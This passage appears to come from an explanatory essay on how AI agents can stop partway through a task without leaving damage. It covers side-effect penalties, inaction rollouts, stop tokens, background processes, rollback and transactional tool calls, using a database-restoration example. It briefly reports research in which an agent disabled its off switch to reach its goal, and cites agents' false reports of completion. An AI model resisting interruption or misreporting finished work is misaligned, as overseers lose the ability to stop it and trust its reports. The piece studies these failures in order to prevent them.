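If the agent schedules the deletion for midnight instead of carrying it out at once, all 100 records are still there at the next step, so a direct comparison shows no loss. After midnight, the table is missing from the stepwise baseline too, so the penalty never counts the deletion.

Krakovna and colleagues correct this with inaction rollouts. They simulate two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one starting from the state after its action and the other from the baseline state. For the scheduled deletion, the table disappears in one future and survives in the other. The penalty is a weighted sum of the differences, with later steps counting for less:

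$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k d_k,$$

where $d_k$ is the number of records missing $k$ steps later and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. If the deletion takes effect after two steps and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the penalty for scheduling it is $100 \times 0.9^2 = 81$.

Even with rollouts, the comparison fails when doing nothing would be a disaster. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so a penalty based on no-ops won't count coffee that the agent spills in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better baseline would have the car follow the road, but such a baseline is hard to define for every task. Similarly, if the agent also removes users' permission to read the table while the table is missing, the comparison can show no immediate loss, because there is nothing to read.

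*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a further problem with the stepwise form. An agent must open the door of a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. With inaction rollouts, the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the vase breaks if the agent then does nothing. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty, and the agent has no incentive to save the vase by closing the door.

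The deletion is like opening the door, and the restoration is like closing it. Krakovna and colleagues recommended the initial baseline in 2020 because it gives the agent a reason to close the door. In that baseline, the agent never left the house and the vase is intact.

They acknowledge that this brings back the incentive to undo useful work. Closing the door and returning the vase to the conveyor belt both reverse an earlier action, but only closing the door is desirable. They suggest addressing this through the task reward, by rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete. An agent rewarded for as long as the table held the corrected addresses would lose that reward if it put the errors back.

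Using the initial baseline may also fail to keep an agent from resisting interruption. In the 2018 experiments, an agent in one simulation could disable its off switch to reach its goal. Penalties that used the initial baseline and counted only losses didn't prevent this, but those that also counted gains did. An agent can have a good reason to finish a restoration, but people still need to be able to stop it.

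### Why a stop token isn't a no-op

The calculation for stopping halfway treated the stop as a no-op, which is right only for a single step. An agent acts again at the step after a no-op, but once a stop token ends its turn, it can't act until something calls it again.

Suppose users send 20 requests a minute to the missing table. If the agent waits one minute and then restores the table, 20 requests fail. If it ends its turn at 6 p.m. and the user returns at 8 a.m., 16,800 fail. The agent can't control how long this pause lasts, even if something goes wrong.

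*Prime Agent* (2026) describes a system that represents this difference in its session states. An agent's session is "running" during a turn or a tool call and "idle" when it is loaded but has no active turn. The system can also unload a session, which makes it "inactive", and later recover it from saved data. A message can wake the agent, but an idle session doesn't check for outside changes on its own.

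Processes that the agent started may keep running after it ends its turn. For example, the agent might start the restoration as a ten-minute background job and then stop. The table will be complete if the job succeeds, but if it fails after 40 records, the table will stay at 40 until someone notices. If the agent had waited with no-ops instead, it could have seen the error and tried again.

What happens to background jobs depends on the runtime. In Fei and colleagues' research tests, the runtime killed an unfinished forecasting job when the model ended its turn. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, reports that Claude and Gemini left background processes behind while Codex cleaned them up. Either policy can cause damage, because killing the restoration job leaves the table incomplete, while a job left running may keep changing the database after the user thinks the work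 is over.

Some runtimes therefore track the processes separately from the model's turn. *ContractWarden* (2026), a system that restricts what agents can damage, enforces its rules for a task until every process descended from that task has ended. *AgentEvolver* (2026) gives agents separate states for idling, stopping and having exited, so that work still running remains visible after a task finishes.

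### When an agent can stop without leaving damage

Stopping is unlikely to add damage if nothing the agent started is still pending, its changes are complete or reversed, and whoever takes over knows what remains. These conditions don't guarantee a good outcome. An agent that stops before the deletion can meet all of them and make nothing worse, but still leave ten customers with wrong addresses.

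The rule about pending work also needs an exception. If a user asks an agent to start a web server, the server should keep running after the agent stops. A background process is a problem when nobody is responsible for it or knows how to stop it.

To know whether a change is complete, the agent has to check the state of the system. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) examines tools whose reply doesn't match what they did. A restoration could write all 100 records and then return an error because the connection failed. If the agent tries again, the table may contain 200 records. The paper proposes checking the state before retrying. Before ending its turn, the agent could likewise count the records to see whether the restoration is complete.

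Reversing a change is often harder. According to *POLAR* (2026), researchers in classical planning call an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the original state. Deleting the table is reversible in this sense if the agent has kept a copy of the old records. *Revisable by Design* (2026) states that a program can always roll back an agent's context by cutting text from it, but whether a change to the outside world can be rolled back depends on the action. Rolling back only the context after the deletion would be dangerous, because the agent would proceed as if the table still existed.

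*L3M* (2026), a runtime that can return an agent to an earlier turn, has the same limit. It restores files from a journal of changes, but it can't undo a web request that has left the computer. If the missing table caused another company's system to cancel 100 orders, restoring the records wouldn't reinstate the orders. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, calls rollback the rarest capability, and reversal of outside effects such as payments or deletions rarer still. It also notes that a system has to record how to undo an action at the time it takes the action.

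Rollback also needs a trigger. POLAR describes SagaLLM, a system that prepares an undo action for each step of a task and runs those actions in reverse order if the task fails. But a halfway stop may not look like a failure, because the deletion worked and the model ended its turn normally.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) groups tool calls into transactions, whose effects become final together. Until a transaction is complete, the system holds back any effects that can be delayed. If the transaction is abandoned, the system discards those effects and tries to undo any that have already reached the outside world. In the paper's tests, this improved recovery from deliberately introduced faults. To protect the table from a halfway stop, a runtime would also need to abandon any transaction that was still open when the model ended its turn. The user would then keep the 100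 old records.

A safer order of steps makes much of this unnecessary. The agent could load the corrected copy under a temporary name, check that it has 100 records, swap the names of the two tables in a single operation, and only then delete the old one. Wherever it stopped, users would find a full table, and at worst a leftover copy would take up space.

Another option is to let the model return to an earlier state itself. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent can do this by calling a tool, and it takes back with it a lesson about what went wrong. An agent that deleted the table and then found the corrected copy unreadable could use such a tool instead of stopping or improvising, if the rollback covered the database.

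A user may also interrupt the job. If the user writes "Stop, leave the table as it was" just after the deletion, stopping immediately would leave the table changed, contrary to the rest of the instruction. The agent should restore the old records before it ends its turn. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. The models often continued with outdated assumptions or failed to change the website to match the new request.

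If the agent can't finish or reverse the job, it should say so before it stops, and report that the old table is gone, which file holds the corrected copy, and that the restoration has not begun. If someone reads this message, it could shorten the outage from hours to minutes. In an unattended run, a program has to receive it instead. *Quine* (2026) runs each agent as an ordinary operating-system process, which ends with a status code that its parent process can inspect. The parent can then start another agent to complete the restoration. A stop token doesn't provide this information, and the text before it may be wrong, as in the false reports of completion that Wang and colleagues recorded.

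If a program shows text as the model writes it and the output ends at "Then spray the tiles with vinegar", the program can't take back a dangerous sentence the user has already seen. It could hold the answer back until the model finishes, much as Atomix holds back the effects of a tool call, but the user would have to wait and the model might still leave out the warning about bleach. The simplest protection is for the model to write "Rinse off all the bleach" before it mentions the vinegar.
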